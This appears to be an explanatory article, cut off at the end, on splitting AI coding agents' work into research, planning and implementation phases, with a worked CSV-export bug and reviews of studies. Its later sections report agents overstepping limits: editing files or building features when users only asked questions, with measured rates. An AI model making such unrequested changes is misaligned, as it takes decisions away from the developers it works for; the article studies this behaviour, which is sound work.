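# Separating research, planning and implementation in the work of AI coding agents, and why agents cross the boundaries

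## What are the research, planning and implementation phases?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop to read files, run commands and edit code. Many developers split the agent's work on a bug or new feature into three phases. In the research phase, the agent describes the existing code. In the planning phase, it writes out the change it intends to make, and in the implementation phase, it makes that change. A phase boundary is the point up to which the agent may only research or plan. Agents often cross it early. For example, a developer asks how some code works, and the agent responds with a diagnosis, a recommended fix, or a file it has already edited.

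### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. The program around it, called the harness, gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls. For example, Anthropic, which makes both Claude Code and Claude, describes Claude Code as a harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, a note on permissions, the name of the current folder and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt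 and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls. The cycle stops when the model produces a message and no further tool call, and control returns to the user.

The model retains nothing from one query to the next, so the prompt must contain all the information it needs. *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025) concludes that, short of training the model, a user can affect the output only through the contents of the context window. This window is the text the model can process at one time, including instructions, files it has read, earlier steps and, as Bolin notes, its own output. Its size is fixed, and a long search through a large project can fill it. The harness then replaces the conversation with a summary. Detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which recommends putting lasting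 rules in a context file. This file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is kept in the project, and the harness loads it at the start of a session.

Another way to save space is to use a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts, with its own context window and tools. The subagent might search two hundred files and return half a page, and only that half page enters the first agent's window.

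This loop has no separate phases. Anthropic describes Claude Code's work as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but adds that these "blend together", with the model choosing each step based on the last result. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent may run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, all in one turn. A model that has an editing tool can request an edit on any pass through the loop. If a developer wants research to finish before planning starts, and planning to finish before editing starts, that order has to come from instructions, the choice of tools, or a person who starts each phase separately.

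### The phases and their documents

The idea of planning before acting predates the current tools. Many coding agents derive from ReAct, a 2022 design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that extends ReAct with a separate thinking step before each action. Developers of early bug-fixing agents also wrote the order of work into the prompt: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the code, and run the reproduction again.

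The best-documented version of the three phases comes from HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for working with coding agents. Dex and colleagues used it there through 2025. AI That Works' *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2025), the notes to a live programming session that Dex co-hosted, briefly defines each phase. Research means understanding the problem and how the system works today, including the relevant filenames. Planning means writing a step-by-step outline of the changes, and implementation means carrying out the plan and testing along the way. Each phase has its own prompt, which describes the phase's inputs and outputs in more detail.

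Research starts from a question or a ticket, which is a written request for a change or a bug fix. Under *Research Codebase*, a copy of the research prompt adapted for the code editor Zed, the agent reads in full any file the user has mentioned, breaks the question into parts and gives these to subagents that work in parallel. One kind of subagent finds where the relevant code is, and another works out what it does. In the definitions that the developer Mikayla Maki copied into a project, the first kind has tools for searching and listing files, the second also has one for reading them, and neither has one for editing. The main agent waits for all the subagents to finish, then writes a research document containing the question, a summary, detailed findings with file names and line numbers, notes on architecture and history, and open questions. A header records the date and the exact version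 of the code, since the description may not hold for the next version.

For planning, the agent takes the ticket and any research documents. Following HumanLayer's planning prompt, *Implementation Plan*, it checks the ticket against the code and asks the user only questions it cannot answer from the code. It then lays out design options and seeks agreement on an outline before it writes the details. The agent still reads a good deal of code in this phase, but now it also makes recommendations. The resulting plan describes the current and desired end states, lists the changes file by file, and has a section for what the work will leave alone. Its success criteria are divided into checks that an agent can run and checks that need a person. HumanLayer allows no open questions in a finished plan.

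Implementation starts from an approved plan. Under *Implement Plan*, the agent reads the plan, the ticket and every file they mention, then works through the plan one stage at a time. After each stage it runs the automated checks, ticks off the finished items in the plan file and pauses for a person to do the manual tests. If the code differs from what the plan assumed, the agent should stop, report what it expected and what it found, and ask how to proceed. The phase produces the changed code and an updated plan file.

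HumanLayer also built the order of the phases into its ticket tracker. In Maki's copy of the rules, a ticket passes through twelve states and is ready for development only once someone has approved the plan. A review of the research is optional. The phases were never rigid in practice. Dex speaks of "three (ish)" steps, and sometimes skips research or runs several rounds of it. HumanLayer's *The Multiplayer Coding Agent Workspace* now lists six phases, including separate ones for questions, design and structure, but keeps the same underlying order.

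Many coding tools offer a simpler form of this as a plan mode, in which the agent should read and plan but change nothing until the user approves. In Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent researches the codebase, asks questions and writes a plan that the user can edit before building. Replit's *Plan Mode* also lets users plan without changing an app's code or data, and Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a mode with read-only tools. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* recommends starting in plan mode by default and saving the approved plan in the project as plan.md. *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) mentions that the agent pi had no plan mode and that Amp, another agent, was dropping its own.

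A plan mode typically separates implementation from the earlier phases but does not separate research from planning. The agent moves from describing the code to recommending changes without anyone's approval.

### One ticket, three phases

A small fictional case shows what each phase should produce. A company's web application lets customers export reports as CSV files, which are plain-text tables. A support engineer files a ticket because exported reports sometimes lack their last row. The export function, in reports/export.py, looks like this.

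```python
PAGE = 500

def export_report(report_id, out):
    offset = 0
    while True:
        rows = fetch_rows(report_id, offset, PAGE + 1)
        more = len(rows) >= PAGE
        if more:
            rows = rows[:-1]
        write_rows(out, rows)
        if not more:
            return
        offset += PAGE
```

The function handles a report in pages of 500 rows. It requests 501 rows each time, because a 501st row means that another page follows. It then drops the extra row, which will appear again as the first row of the next page.

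The developer gives the agent the ticket and asks how rows get from the database into an exported file. A proper research document, shortened, would read:

```markdown
# Research: how a report becomes an exported file
Date: 2026-11-30    Commit: 4e1c9a7

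## Summary
The download page and the nightly email job both call
export_report(). It reads rows in pages and passes each
page to a CSV writer.

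## Detailed findings
- web/routes.py:88          download page calls export_report()
- jobs/nightly.py:31        email job calls export_report()
- reports/store.py:52       fetch_rows() returns rows in date
                            order, up to a limit
- reports/export.py:17      export_report() requests 501 rows
- reports/export.py:18-20   if 500 or more rows come back, it
                            drops the last one
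- reports/export.py:21-24   it writes the rest; after a drop, it
                            requests the next page, 500 rows on
- reports/csv_writer.py:12  write_rows() writes every row it gets
- tests/test_export.py:9    the one export test uses 20 rows

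## Open questions
- The ticket gives no row counts for the affected reports.
```

The document includes the cause of the missing row, at lines 18 to 20, and a careful reader may well spot it. But the document presents this as one fact about the code among others and does not call it a fault, so it is still a description rather than a diagnosis, though only narrowly.

In the planning phase the agent may conclude that the function drops a row it should keep when the last page has exactly 500 rows. Suppose a report has 1,000 rows. The first request returns 501, which the function handles correctly. The second returns the remaining 500. Since 500 counts as "500 or more", the function drops the last row as if it belonged to a third page. The third request starts after row 1,000 and returns nothing, so the file ends at row 999. A report of 1,001 rows comes out complete, which explains the "sometimes"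 in the ticket.

```markdown
# Plan: keep the last row in exported reports

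## Current state
Reports whose length is a multiple of 500 lose their last row.

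## Desired end state
Every exported file has as many rows as its report.

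## What we are not doing
- Changing the page size
- Re-sending past nightly emails

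## Changes
1. reports/export.py:18   replace >= with >
2. tests/test_export.py   add reports of 499, 500, 501
                          and 1,000 rows

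## Success criteria
Automated: make test
Manual: download a 1,000-row report and count the rows
```

The developer reads this, perhaps objects that some customers need the past emails again, and approves a version. The agent then adds the tests and changes one line:

```diff
-        more = len(rows) >= PAGE
+        more = len(rows) > PAGE
```

### Early proposals and early edits

Now suppose the same developer asks the same question, and the research document ends differently:

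```markdown
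## Root cause
Off-by-one error at reports/export.py:18.

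## Recommended fix
Replace >= with >. Consider rewriting the paging logic.
```

This is an early proposal, meaning a fix, diagnosis or recommendation that the agent gives when the developer asked only for a description of the code. It happens to be correct, apart from the unnecessary rewrite. It would still be early if it had wrongly blamed the CSV writer for closing the file too soon, a plausible cause of missing last rows, because whether a proposal is early depends on what the developer asked for. If the developer had asked why the row goes missing, the first of the two headings would have been the answer.

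Practice has varied, and may have shifted, on whether research should cover causes. Dex allowed research to include "potential causes of a problem", while a later version of *Research Codebase* rules out root cause analysis unless the user asks for it. Under Dex's looser rule, the root cause could stay in the document and only the recommended fix would not belong.

In the other failure, the agent reads export_report(), notices the comparison, changes it, runs the one existing test and reports that it has fixed the bug. This is an early edit, a change the agent makes to files or systems when it should only be researching or planning. The change also affects the nightly email job, and the developer, who wanted to know how the export works, had no say in it. The two failures differ in the planning phase, when the developer wants a proposal but an edit is still early.

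A permission system can stop the early edit because the model can change export.py only by requesting a tool call, which has to go through the harness. The harness can refuse the call, require the developer's approval first, or leave the editing tool off the list it offers the model. Claude Code puts tool calls through a series of such checks, which Anthropic describes in its documentation. Reading a file in the working folder needs no special rule. Shell commands complicate this because they can also write to files, but the harness can still block them.

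Permission limits do not stop an agent from proposing a change too early. In the loop that Bolin describes, the model returns either a tool call or a message, and a proposal can be just a message. Anthropic says that without tools Claude "can only respond with text", which is enough for a proposal. Tightening permissions when the agent moves back from planning to research would not help, because both phases need tools for reading and one document to write in. A rule that lets the agent write to the research folder applies only to the file's path, which is the same whether the document's last heading is "Open questions" or "Recommended fix". A developer could have a second model read the research document and reject any diagnosis in it, but this would be a judgement about meaning rather than a permission check, and the second model could get it wrong.

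## What is gained and lost by separating them?

Separating the phases adds documents to write and read, and at least one point where the agent waits for a person. HumanLayer's argument that this is worth the trouble starts with the context window.

### A short document in place of a long history

By the time an agent has learned how a feature works, its context window holds search results, whole files, test logs and a few mistaken guesses. Little of this helps with the next step. In HumanLayer's workflow, the agent condenses it into a document, and the next phase can start from that document in a fresh window. Dex tries to keep the window between 40 and 60% full, depending on the difficulty of the problem, because he expects worse output from a fuller one. In the CSV export example, the agent might read a dozen files to write a research document of about 25 lines.

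Dex gives no measurements for the 40–60% range, but the general idea has some support. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar workflow at Infobip, a cloud communications company, and cites a report by the company Chroma in which models did worse on longer inputs even when the task was trivial.

Saving context matters more when the model's context window is small. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, with and without automatic trimming of the history. With a window of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), trimming raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points. With 128,000 tokens, it raised the rate by only 2.7 points. Most of the gain came from runs that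 would otherwise have overflowed the window and stopped. These were single tasks of at most 300 steps, and a long project could still overflow the larger window. For an ordinary bug fix, though, saving context looks like a fairly weak reason to separate research, planning and implementation.

Shortening also loses detail. Some of Fan and colleagues' agents could retrieve the text that the harness had removed, but they rarely did, and having the option did not help them solve more tasks. The loss is more serious when the agent never put a fact in the document, because the planner has no particular reason to look for it.

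### Reading plans instead of code

HumanLayer adopted its workflow while Dex was working with a developer who submitted 2,000 lines of Go code every few days. Dex could not keep up with that much code, but he could read a 200-line plan. Dietert makes the same argument with a 300-line plan in *Slop is a Skill Issue*, the slides for a talk on the same method. For Dex, the main benefit is that everyone on the team keeps up with how the code is changing and why. Correcting a plan also takes little work because no code exists yet.

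All this depends on people reading the plans properly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic suspects that many users approve the single requests out of habit. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Plans come up less often and cover more, so users have more reason to think about them.

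Still, the 39% is weak evidence that users read plans carefully. A user might reject a plan because it is wrong, because they have changed their mind, or just to add a detail. Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands that deserve approval, so a low rejection rate for them is partly appropriate.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but reviewed the resulting code line by line, the reverse of what HumanLayer recommends. Another said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the result later.

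Even a careful reviewer can miss what a plan leaves out. One interviewee described a plan that overlooked a network constraint documented deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". An agent that reads only the code cannot find such constraints, so review is most useful when the reviewer knows things the agent has no access to.

### Mistakes that spread

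Dex wants reviewers to concentrate on the earliest documents, because mistakes there do the most damage. He says a bad line in a plan can lead to hundreds of bad lines of code, and a misunderstanding in the research to thousands. The numbers are rhetorical, but it is plausible that early mistakes multiply this way. If the research on the export had wrongly placed the fault in the CSV writer, the plan would probably have called for changes to the wrong file, and the new tests would have covered the wrong function.

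In Microsoft's *Verification-driven tooling prompts for fast-moving codebases* (2026), an engineer describes a team that wanted a script to find dead code, meaning code that nothing uses. The team had an agent research the options first, but the working definition of dead code left out unused private members, such as a private function that nothing in its class calls. The agent recommended tools, and the ones the team chose could not detect these members. The gap surfaced only later, and the team never fixed the script.

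This supports the claim that research errors spread, but it does little to show that a research phase prevents them, since the team had one and the error got through anyway. A research document helps people catch errors only if someone checks it. The engineer now recommends a checklist that requires the agent to supply, for each kind of dead code, a small example, the command that should flag it and the expected result. Adding an unused private method and running the tools would have exposed the gap straight away.

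Dex had similar experiences. When he had an agent research a bug in BAML, a programming language for working with language models, it concluded that the code was correct and the bug report was wrong. He read this, threw it out and started the research again with more guidance. Another time, he and a colleague tried to remove a large dependency, Hadoop, from the Java version of the data-storage library Parquet. The research did not follow the chain of dependencies far enough, and they failed after seven hours of work. He concluded that such a job probably needs at least one person who knows the codebase well.

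Separation might make some errors harder to catch. An agent that has just read export.py still has the code in its context window when it starts to plan, but a planner that starts from a summary may accept it without checking the code. HumanLayer's planning prompt guards against this by having the agent check the code again, which uses some of the space that the summary saved.

### HumanLayer's results

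The most striking evidence for the workflow also comes from BAML, which has about 300,000 lines of Rust code. Dex calls himself an amateur in Rust at best and had never worked on the project. While the second round of research on the bug was running, he got impatient and had the agent write a plan without it. He then had it write another plan from the finished research. He thought that both would have worked, but that the plan based on research fixed the bug in the best place and proposed tests that matched the project's conventions. A maintainer approved that version by the next morning. This is the closest HumanLayer's account comes to a controlled comparison, but it covers only one bug, and the research behind the better plan had already benefited from Dex's corrections.

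A few weeks later, Dex and Vaibhav, his co-host on the live programming sessions, produced 35,000 lines of code for BAML in about seven hours, with three spent on research and planning and four on implementation. The code let users cancel running operations and added support for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a web browser. Vaibhav estimated that each feature would have taken a senior engineer three to five days. If his estimate is right, the pair did six to ten days of work in a little under two person-days, a gain of roughly three to six times.

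I would not lean on that figure.

The seven hours of work produced drafts, and the cancellation feature needed more work before the project accepted it. The WebAssembly feature was still awaiting acceptance when Dex published his account. Nobody built the same features without the phases, so much of the gain may have come from the agent itself, or from having someone available who knew the codebase. Dex was also launching a product for this way of working, although he says the workflow is probably wrong for most teams.

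### Comparisons with and without planning

The practice has spread widely with little evidence about whether it improves results. In *spec-driven development*, a related approach, agents implement a written specification. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) counts such files in over 73,000 public GitHub repositories. Kapetanovic and colleagues favour separate phases but concede that practitioners have no established way to measure whether phases work better than unstructured delegation. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) lists the effect of plan files on outcomes as the most pressing open question.

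The controlled experiments from 2026 each cover only part of the workflow. The closest is in O'Connor's *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (2026). He ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 80 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, with and without an instruction to research, plan, implement and verify. In the experimental harness he used, the model writes the program that controls its own loop.

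| Reasoning effort | Solved without the instruction | Solved with it | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 of 80 | 35 of 80 | +56% |
| Medium | 36 of 80 | 40 of 80 | +6% |
| High | 40 of 80 | 43 of 80 | −7% |

The gains are small enough to be due to chance. At medium effort, results were better with the instruction on eight tasks and worse on four, and twelve flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 39% of the time.

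Fan and colleagues also tested models with and without a plan, which was a to-do list that the model wrote at the start and updated as it worked. On SWE-bench Verified, the list raised the weakest model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because without it, that model tended to stop before editing anything. For the two strongest models, the list lowered the success rate slightly, by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points, and cut costs by about 30%. Much of the saving came from the models checking less after the edit, which a developer may not welcome.

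Agents that planned first did worse in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), where an agent builds a program and then extends it through a series of new specifications. Across three GPT models, a prompt that required a written plan lowered the share of stages that passed every test by an average of 3.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the share fell from 14.8% to 8.2%. With a plan, the code started out cleaner, with less duplication and fewer overgrown functions, but deteriorated at much the same rate as without one. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to planning, because the baseline for each model was its best run with the plain prompt.

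The benefit of planning first seems to depend a good deal on the quality of the plan. *DCAS* (2026) reports that a model's pass rate rose by 5.4 points to 48.2% when it wrote its own plan first, and by 15 points when a frontier model wrote the plan. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that, for graphics processor code, planning lowered the success rate without feedback from earlier attempts and raised it with that feedback. Felder and colleagues also cite a study in which poor plans led to worse results than no plan.

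If good plans help and bad ones hurt, having a person correct the plan could improve the results, but nobody did so in these experiments. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers each review two plans for new features in a bookmark manager. Agents then implemented all 32 plans and made 16 more attempts without a plan. Every implementation passed every test of what the tickets required, so the test results could not show whether the planned ones were better. The tests were also not very strict, since one planned implementation passed without the web and mobile parts of the feature.

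The reviews did change what the agents built. Developers asked for things that the tickets had left open, such as a 30-day limit on keeping deleted bookmarks, and the agents implemented many of these requests. This is a benefit of stopping to review, even if success rates don't measure it. But no controlled comparison from 2026 appears to test the whole workflow, in which a person reviews separate research and planning documents, against the same work done without phases.

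### Conversation and an editable file

Ronacher doubts that planning needs a special mode. He has the agent ask him clarifying questions, answers them in a text editor, and repeats this until he is happy with the file. When he examined Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025, he found mostly a short prompt, some reminders and a plan file in an out-of-the-way folder. The main thing he could not reproduce with his own prompt was the dialog that asks the user to approve the plan. He prefers a file that he can see and edit, and would rather ask the model to plan with him than switch the interface into another mode.

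This is a good argument against plan modes but a weak one against separating planning from implementation. Ronacher still settles the plan before the agent implements it, and he probably reads it more closely than many users of plan mode do. Plan mode adds a stop that the developer does not have to remember to ask for. That may matter little to someone with his habits, but more to developers who tend to continue without pausing.

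Other developers have given up plan modes for practical reasons. Infobip's team plans in the agent's normal mode because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that dedicated modes pushed the agent to write a final plan before it understood the problem well enough. Bui reports that OpenDev's agent sometimes failed to leave plan mode and couldn't edit until a person stepped in. OpenDev has since dropped the mode but still separates planning from implementation, by giving planning to a subagent without editing tools and asking the user to approve the plan.

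### Time, money and small tasks

HumanLayer's team of three was spending about $12,000 a month on Anthropic's Opus models in 2025, though Dex does not say how much of that went to research and planning. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, reviewing and revising a plan in the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex took an average of 8.2 minutes, including the agent's time. With their more structured review tool, it took 18 minutes.

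The usual reply is that a few minutes of review can save hours of rework. One of the interviewees worked without plans early on and ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review". Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens or how much time planning saves. Token costs are less of a worry than they sound. O'Connor's workflow was expensive only at low reasoning effort, and the stronger models in Fan and colleagues' study were cheaper to run with a plan on SWE-bench Verified.

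Even supporters agree that three phases can be too much for small tasks. Dietert calls the workflow "overkill" in some cases, and two of the interviewees send small changes straight to the agent because planning could slow them down. The fix to the CSV export changes a single character, but its research document and plan are many times longer.

But the size of a change is a poor guide to its consequences. That one character also affects the nightly emails, and a developer who did not know this would have learned it from the research. Felder and colleagues' interviewees planned more for unfamiliar systems, sensitive components and work that depended on other teams, which seems a better rule than counting lines.

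### Research without diagnosis

The strictest version of the workflow keeps diagnosis out of the research phase as well. Dietert asks for "Facts not Opinions" in the slides, and the later version of HumanLayer's research prompt is similarly strict. When the task is to fix a bug, this risks leaving out what the planner most needs. It can also weaken the description, because an agent that is not looking for a cause may not know which details matter. "The function reads rows in pages and passes each page to the CSV writer" is a fair summary of export_report(), but it omits the dropped row, so the planner would have to read the function again to find the fault.

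A diagnosis made during research can be wrong, and all the later work may then rest on the error. If Dex had believed the agent that declared the BAML bug invalid, the work would have ended there. Infobip's practitioners also worry about premature opinions from humans, so they keep their own views to themselves during research to avoid anchoring the agent.

A developer can get both a description of the code and a diagnosis of a bug by asking for the diagnosis separately. For example, after reading how a report export works, the developer asks why the last row sometimes goes missing. The agent can then export a test report of 1,000 rows, count 999 in the file and trace the loss to the comparison on line 18. The planner receives the description, the diagnosis and the test result that supports the diagnosis, and the developer can reject the diagnosis and still keep the description.

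There is a little research on what to pass on to the planner. In *PAUSE* (2026), an agent investigates a problem and receives a plan before its first edit. Removing the explicit reasoning left the overall share of solved tasks about the same but changed which tasks the agent solved. *PAUSE* hypothesizes that a few relevant observations of the code and the results of running it help diagnosis more than a long transcript full of untested guesses. This still needs testing, but if it is right, the row count from the test export would help the planner more than several paragraphs of speculation about the CSV writer. A new feature often involves no fault to diagnose, so a plain description may be all the planner needs.

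## How often do agents answer a question with a fix?

Developers often ask coding agents to explain code without asking for any change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) classified the prompts in real sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In 18.2% of the prompts, developers asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour. This was the most common specific request, ahead of git operations, debugging and writing new code.

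In real work, coding agents sometimes answer a question by editing code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 10.2% of them, the agent had gone beyond the request. One of the two recurring patterns in this group was taking a question as permission to change code, but the paper gives no separate rate for it. The method also misses developers who undid the edit without comment, so these figures can't show how often the problem occurs.

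Two other studies from 2026 come closer to measuring how often agents answer a question with a fix. One examines the answers models give to questions about code, and the other counts the edits agents make when a user only asks questions.

### Five hundred questions about existing code

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) tests 20 models on 500 questions about real software projects. The questions come from GitHub Discussions, forums where a project's users ask how it works or how to do something with it. Benchmarks for coding agents more often use GitHub issues, many of which are bug reports. An issue may include an error message and a file name, so an agent can go straight to the suspicious code without learning much about the rest of the project. A discussion question usually starts from what the user wants, and the agent has to find the relevant code itself.

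The 50 projects average about 380,000 lines of code. The questions are probably harder than the ones developers typically ask, because expert reviewers threw out more than half of the final candidates, mostly those that a model could answer without really understanding the project. All 20 models worked inside Claude Code and returned a written answer.

Yang and colleagues scored the answers with checklists. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed one to four facts from the answer that the project's developers had accepted. These facts were worth nine points in total, and clarity was worth one more point. The same model then graded each answer item by item. For each item, it had to write its reason before choosing one of the scores the checklist allowed.

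A checklist for the question about the CSV export might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| `export_report()` reads the report in pages of 500 rows | 3 |
| It requests one extra row to find out whether another page follows | 3 |
| It drops the last row whenever 500 or more rows come back | 3 |
| The answer is clear and well organised | 1 |

The checklist awards points for correct facts and doesn't penalize an unrequested fix. A clear answer that has the first two facts but misses the third would score 70%. An answer with all three would score 100%, even if it also recommended rewriting the paging logic.

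Scores were fairly low. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, 62.7%, and no model gave a perfect answer to more than 27.5% of the questions. The answers also tended to score higher on clarity than on correctness. GPT-5.2 earned the clarity point 84.7% of the time but only 60.3% of the points for facts.

### Edit bias among the low scores

Yang and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers that scored below 60% into five kinds of failure. One is *edit bias*, their name for proposing code changes instead of first understanding the existing code. They report the results for three models but don't say which version of Claude they used.

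| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit bias | 10.4% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Vague or incomplete explanation | 38.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| Found the code but misread it | 29.2% | 43.0% | 26.0% |
| Did not find the relevant files | 17.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Referred to things that do not exist | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

The researchers checked by hand the answers that Gemini 3 Flash had labeled as edit bias. This would catch answers that were wrongly given that label, but not cases of edit bias that the model had labeled as something else.

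The percentages in the table are shares of each model's low-scoring answers, so the top row does not mean that Gemini 3 Pro answers a quarter of all questions with a needless code change. Suppose one model gives 150 low-scoring answers to the 500 questions, and 24% of them show edit bias. That is 36 answers, or 7.2% of all 500. If a weaker model gives 400 low-scoring answers and 10% of them show edit bias, that is 40 answers, or 8%. The weaker model would show edit bias slightly more often, although its percentage in the table would be less than half as high.

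Yang and colleagues do not report how many answers scored below 60%, but their other results set limits. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 51.3% and answered 88 questions (17.6%) perfectly. At least about 130 of its answers must have scored below 60%, because with fewer, its average would have been higher even if they had all scored zero. At most 412 can have scored below 60%, because the other 88 were perfect. If 24% of the low-scoring answers show edit bias, the share among all its answers is between 6% and 20%. The same reasoning gives 1% to 8% for GPT-5.2.

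Even these wide ranges may understate the uncertainty. Every percentage in the Claude and Gemini columns is a whole number, as it would be if the researchers had classified exactly 100 answers from each model. Gemini 3 Pro must have had more than 100 low-scoring answers, so the table may rest on a sample, although the paper describes sorting all of the low-scoring answers. In a sample of 100, chance alone could easily move the 24% by eight points in either direction.

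The selection also leaves out every answer that scored 60% or more. If an agent explained the code correctly and then recommended an unrequested rewrite, it could still score high, and nobody would have checked its answer for edit bias. The ranges above therefore apply only to edit bias in poor answers, and unrequested proposals of all kinds could be much more common.

### What the models had to do

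The figures do not show that any model disobeyed an instruction. Yang and colleagues tell readers that the task is to answer questions about a codebase rather than modify it, but they do not print the prompt the models received or mention telling the models to avoid proposals. The models may have seen little more than the question and Claude Code's usual instructions.

If so, the percentages show what models tend to do when nobody has ruled out a fix. HumanLayer's later research prompt rules out at least a root cause analysis, and the same models might behave quite differently under it. The questions matter too, because many people who post in a project's forum want to get something working and might be glad of a code change even if they phrased their post as a question.

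### The log-location question

The paper's main example of edit bias makes the concept harder to apply. It comes from adk-python, a Python toolkit for building agents. A user asks whether it would be possible to add a setting for where the program saves its logs, because the program fails on Windows with error 1314. The program is trying to create a symlink, a file that only points to another file, and Windows does not let every account do that.

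GPT-5.2 answers that this is possible and explains how. Its plan adds a command-line option and changes the file cli_tools_click.py. This would let the user move the logs, but the program would still try to create a symlink in the new location and still fail. The accepted answer, from the project's maintainer, is to replace the call to `os.symlink` with `shutil.copy2`, so the program makes an ordinary copy. GPT-5.2 scored zero on the checklist items about the cause and its fix.

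GPT-5.2 clearly gave the worse answer, but the maintainer also proposed a code change, along with a diagnosis. The answers differ mainly in whether the change would work, not in how restrained they are. If anything, Yang and colleagues fault GPT-5.2 for taking the user's request too literally. An agent told to describe the code without diagnosing faults or recommending changes could not have given the maintainer's answer.

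In their other example, a user needs something that a small configuration change would provide, but the model proposes rewriting part of the program's core. Here too, they object that the model proposes the wrong change.

Edit bias and early proposals therefore overlap less than their definitions suggest. The adk-python user asked about adding a setting, so a proposal was not early, yet Yang and colleagues treat GPT-5.2's answer as a representative case of edit bias. In the CSV export example, an agent that answers "how do rows get into the file?" with a correct explanation and a correct one-character fix has made an early proposal, but it has no edit bias because it understood the code first.

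These problems need different remedies. Reading the code more carefully would have led GPT-5.2 to the symlink, but it would not stop an agent from adding a "Recommended fix" heading to a research document, and might even make the agent more confident about adding one.

The paper does not break down the edit-bias cases by type of question, so it is unclear how many resemble the log-location question and how many are fixes offered to someone who only wanted an explanation. The 10.4%, 13.0% and 24.0% figures are therefore at best a rough guide to how often agents make early proposals. They do not measure early edits, because the grading covered only the written answers and the paper does not report whether any agent changed a file while answering.

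### Real sessions continued with questions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured edits directly. They studied overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised but serve the user's own goal. Their tests started from real work. Researchers often test for such behaviour by having one model invent a whole scenario for another, but capable models may notice that the scenario is artificial and behave differently.

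The researchers took 100 Claude Code sessions, covering 41 projects, from the collection that Baumann and colleagues published. In each session, a model chose a natural stopping point where the agent had finished responding to the user. The researchers then gave a new agent everything up to that point, as if it had done the work itself.

A second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then played the user for up to three exchanges. It could ask how to do something, such as deploy the application, or whether a feature would be feasible. It could also ask why something in the existing code was slow, or whether there was a better way to do it. Its instructions were never to ask for an action or a change.

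DeepSeek V4 Flash also simulated the computer, writing a plausible result whenever the agent asked to read a file or run a command. There was no real project, so the "edits" in this study are edits that an agent requested and treated as real.

Another instance of DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the agent had changed anything without authorisation. Edits, new files, commits, installations and deployments counted, even if the agent later reversed them. Reading files and running tests did not count, and neither did edits covered by an earlier instruction that was still in force. For example, if the original user had said "implement the following plan", an agent halfway through the plan could answer a question and then continue.

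The judge found unauthorised changes in 31 of 100 sessions for Moonshot's Kimi K3 (95% range roughly 23–41%), 15 of 100 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (9–23%) and 6 of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (3–13%). The ranges are wide because each model had only 100 sessions. Kimi K3's higher rate is probably real, and it fits with Moonshot's own report that the model can be excessively proactive. The difference between the other two models is less certain.

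In one case, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting a run fail, and whether that choice would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms and continued, "Let me fix both files". It then edited three files and made a further change unrelated to either question. In another session, the user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro whether something was feasible, and it built it in response.

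Kimi K3's response is more understandable than the rule might suggest, because a colleague who asks "why did you do it this way?" about code you have just written often does want you to change it. The judge, however, was instructed to treat criticism as a request for a diagnosis or an opinion. This rule is right for a developer who wants to decide about each change, as in a research phase, but it means that some of the 31 cases are misreadings of an ambiguous remark. A developer asking about unfamiliar code would probably see fewer of them.

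### How far the counts carry over

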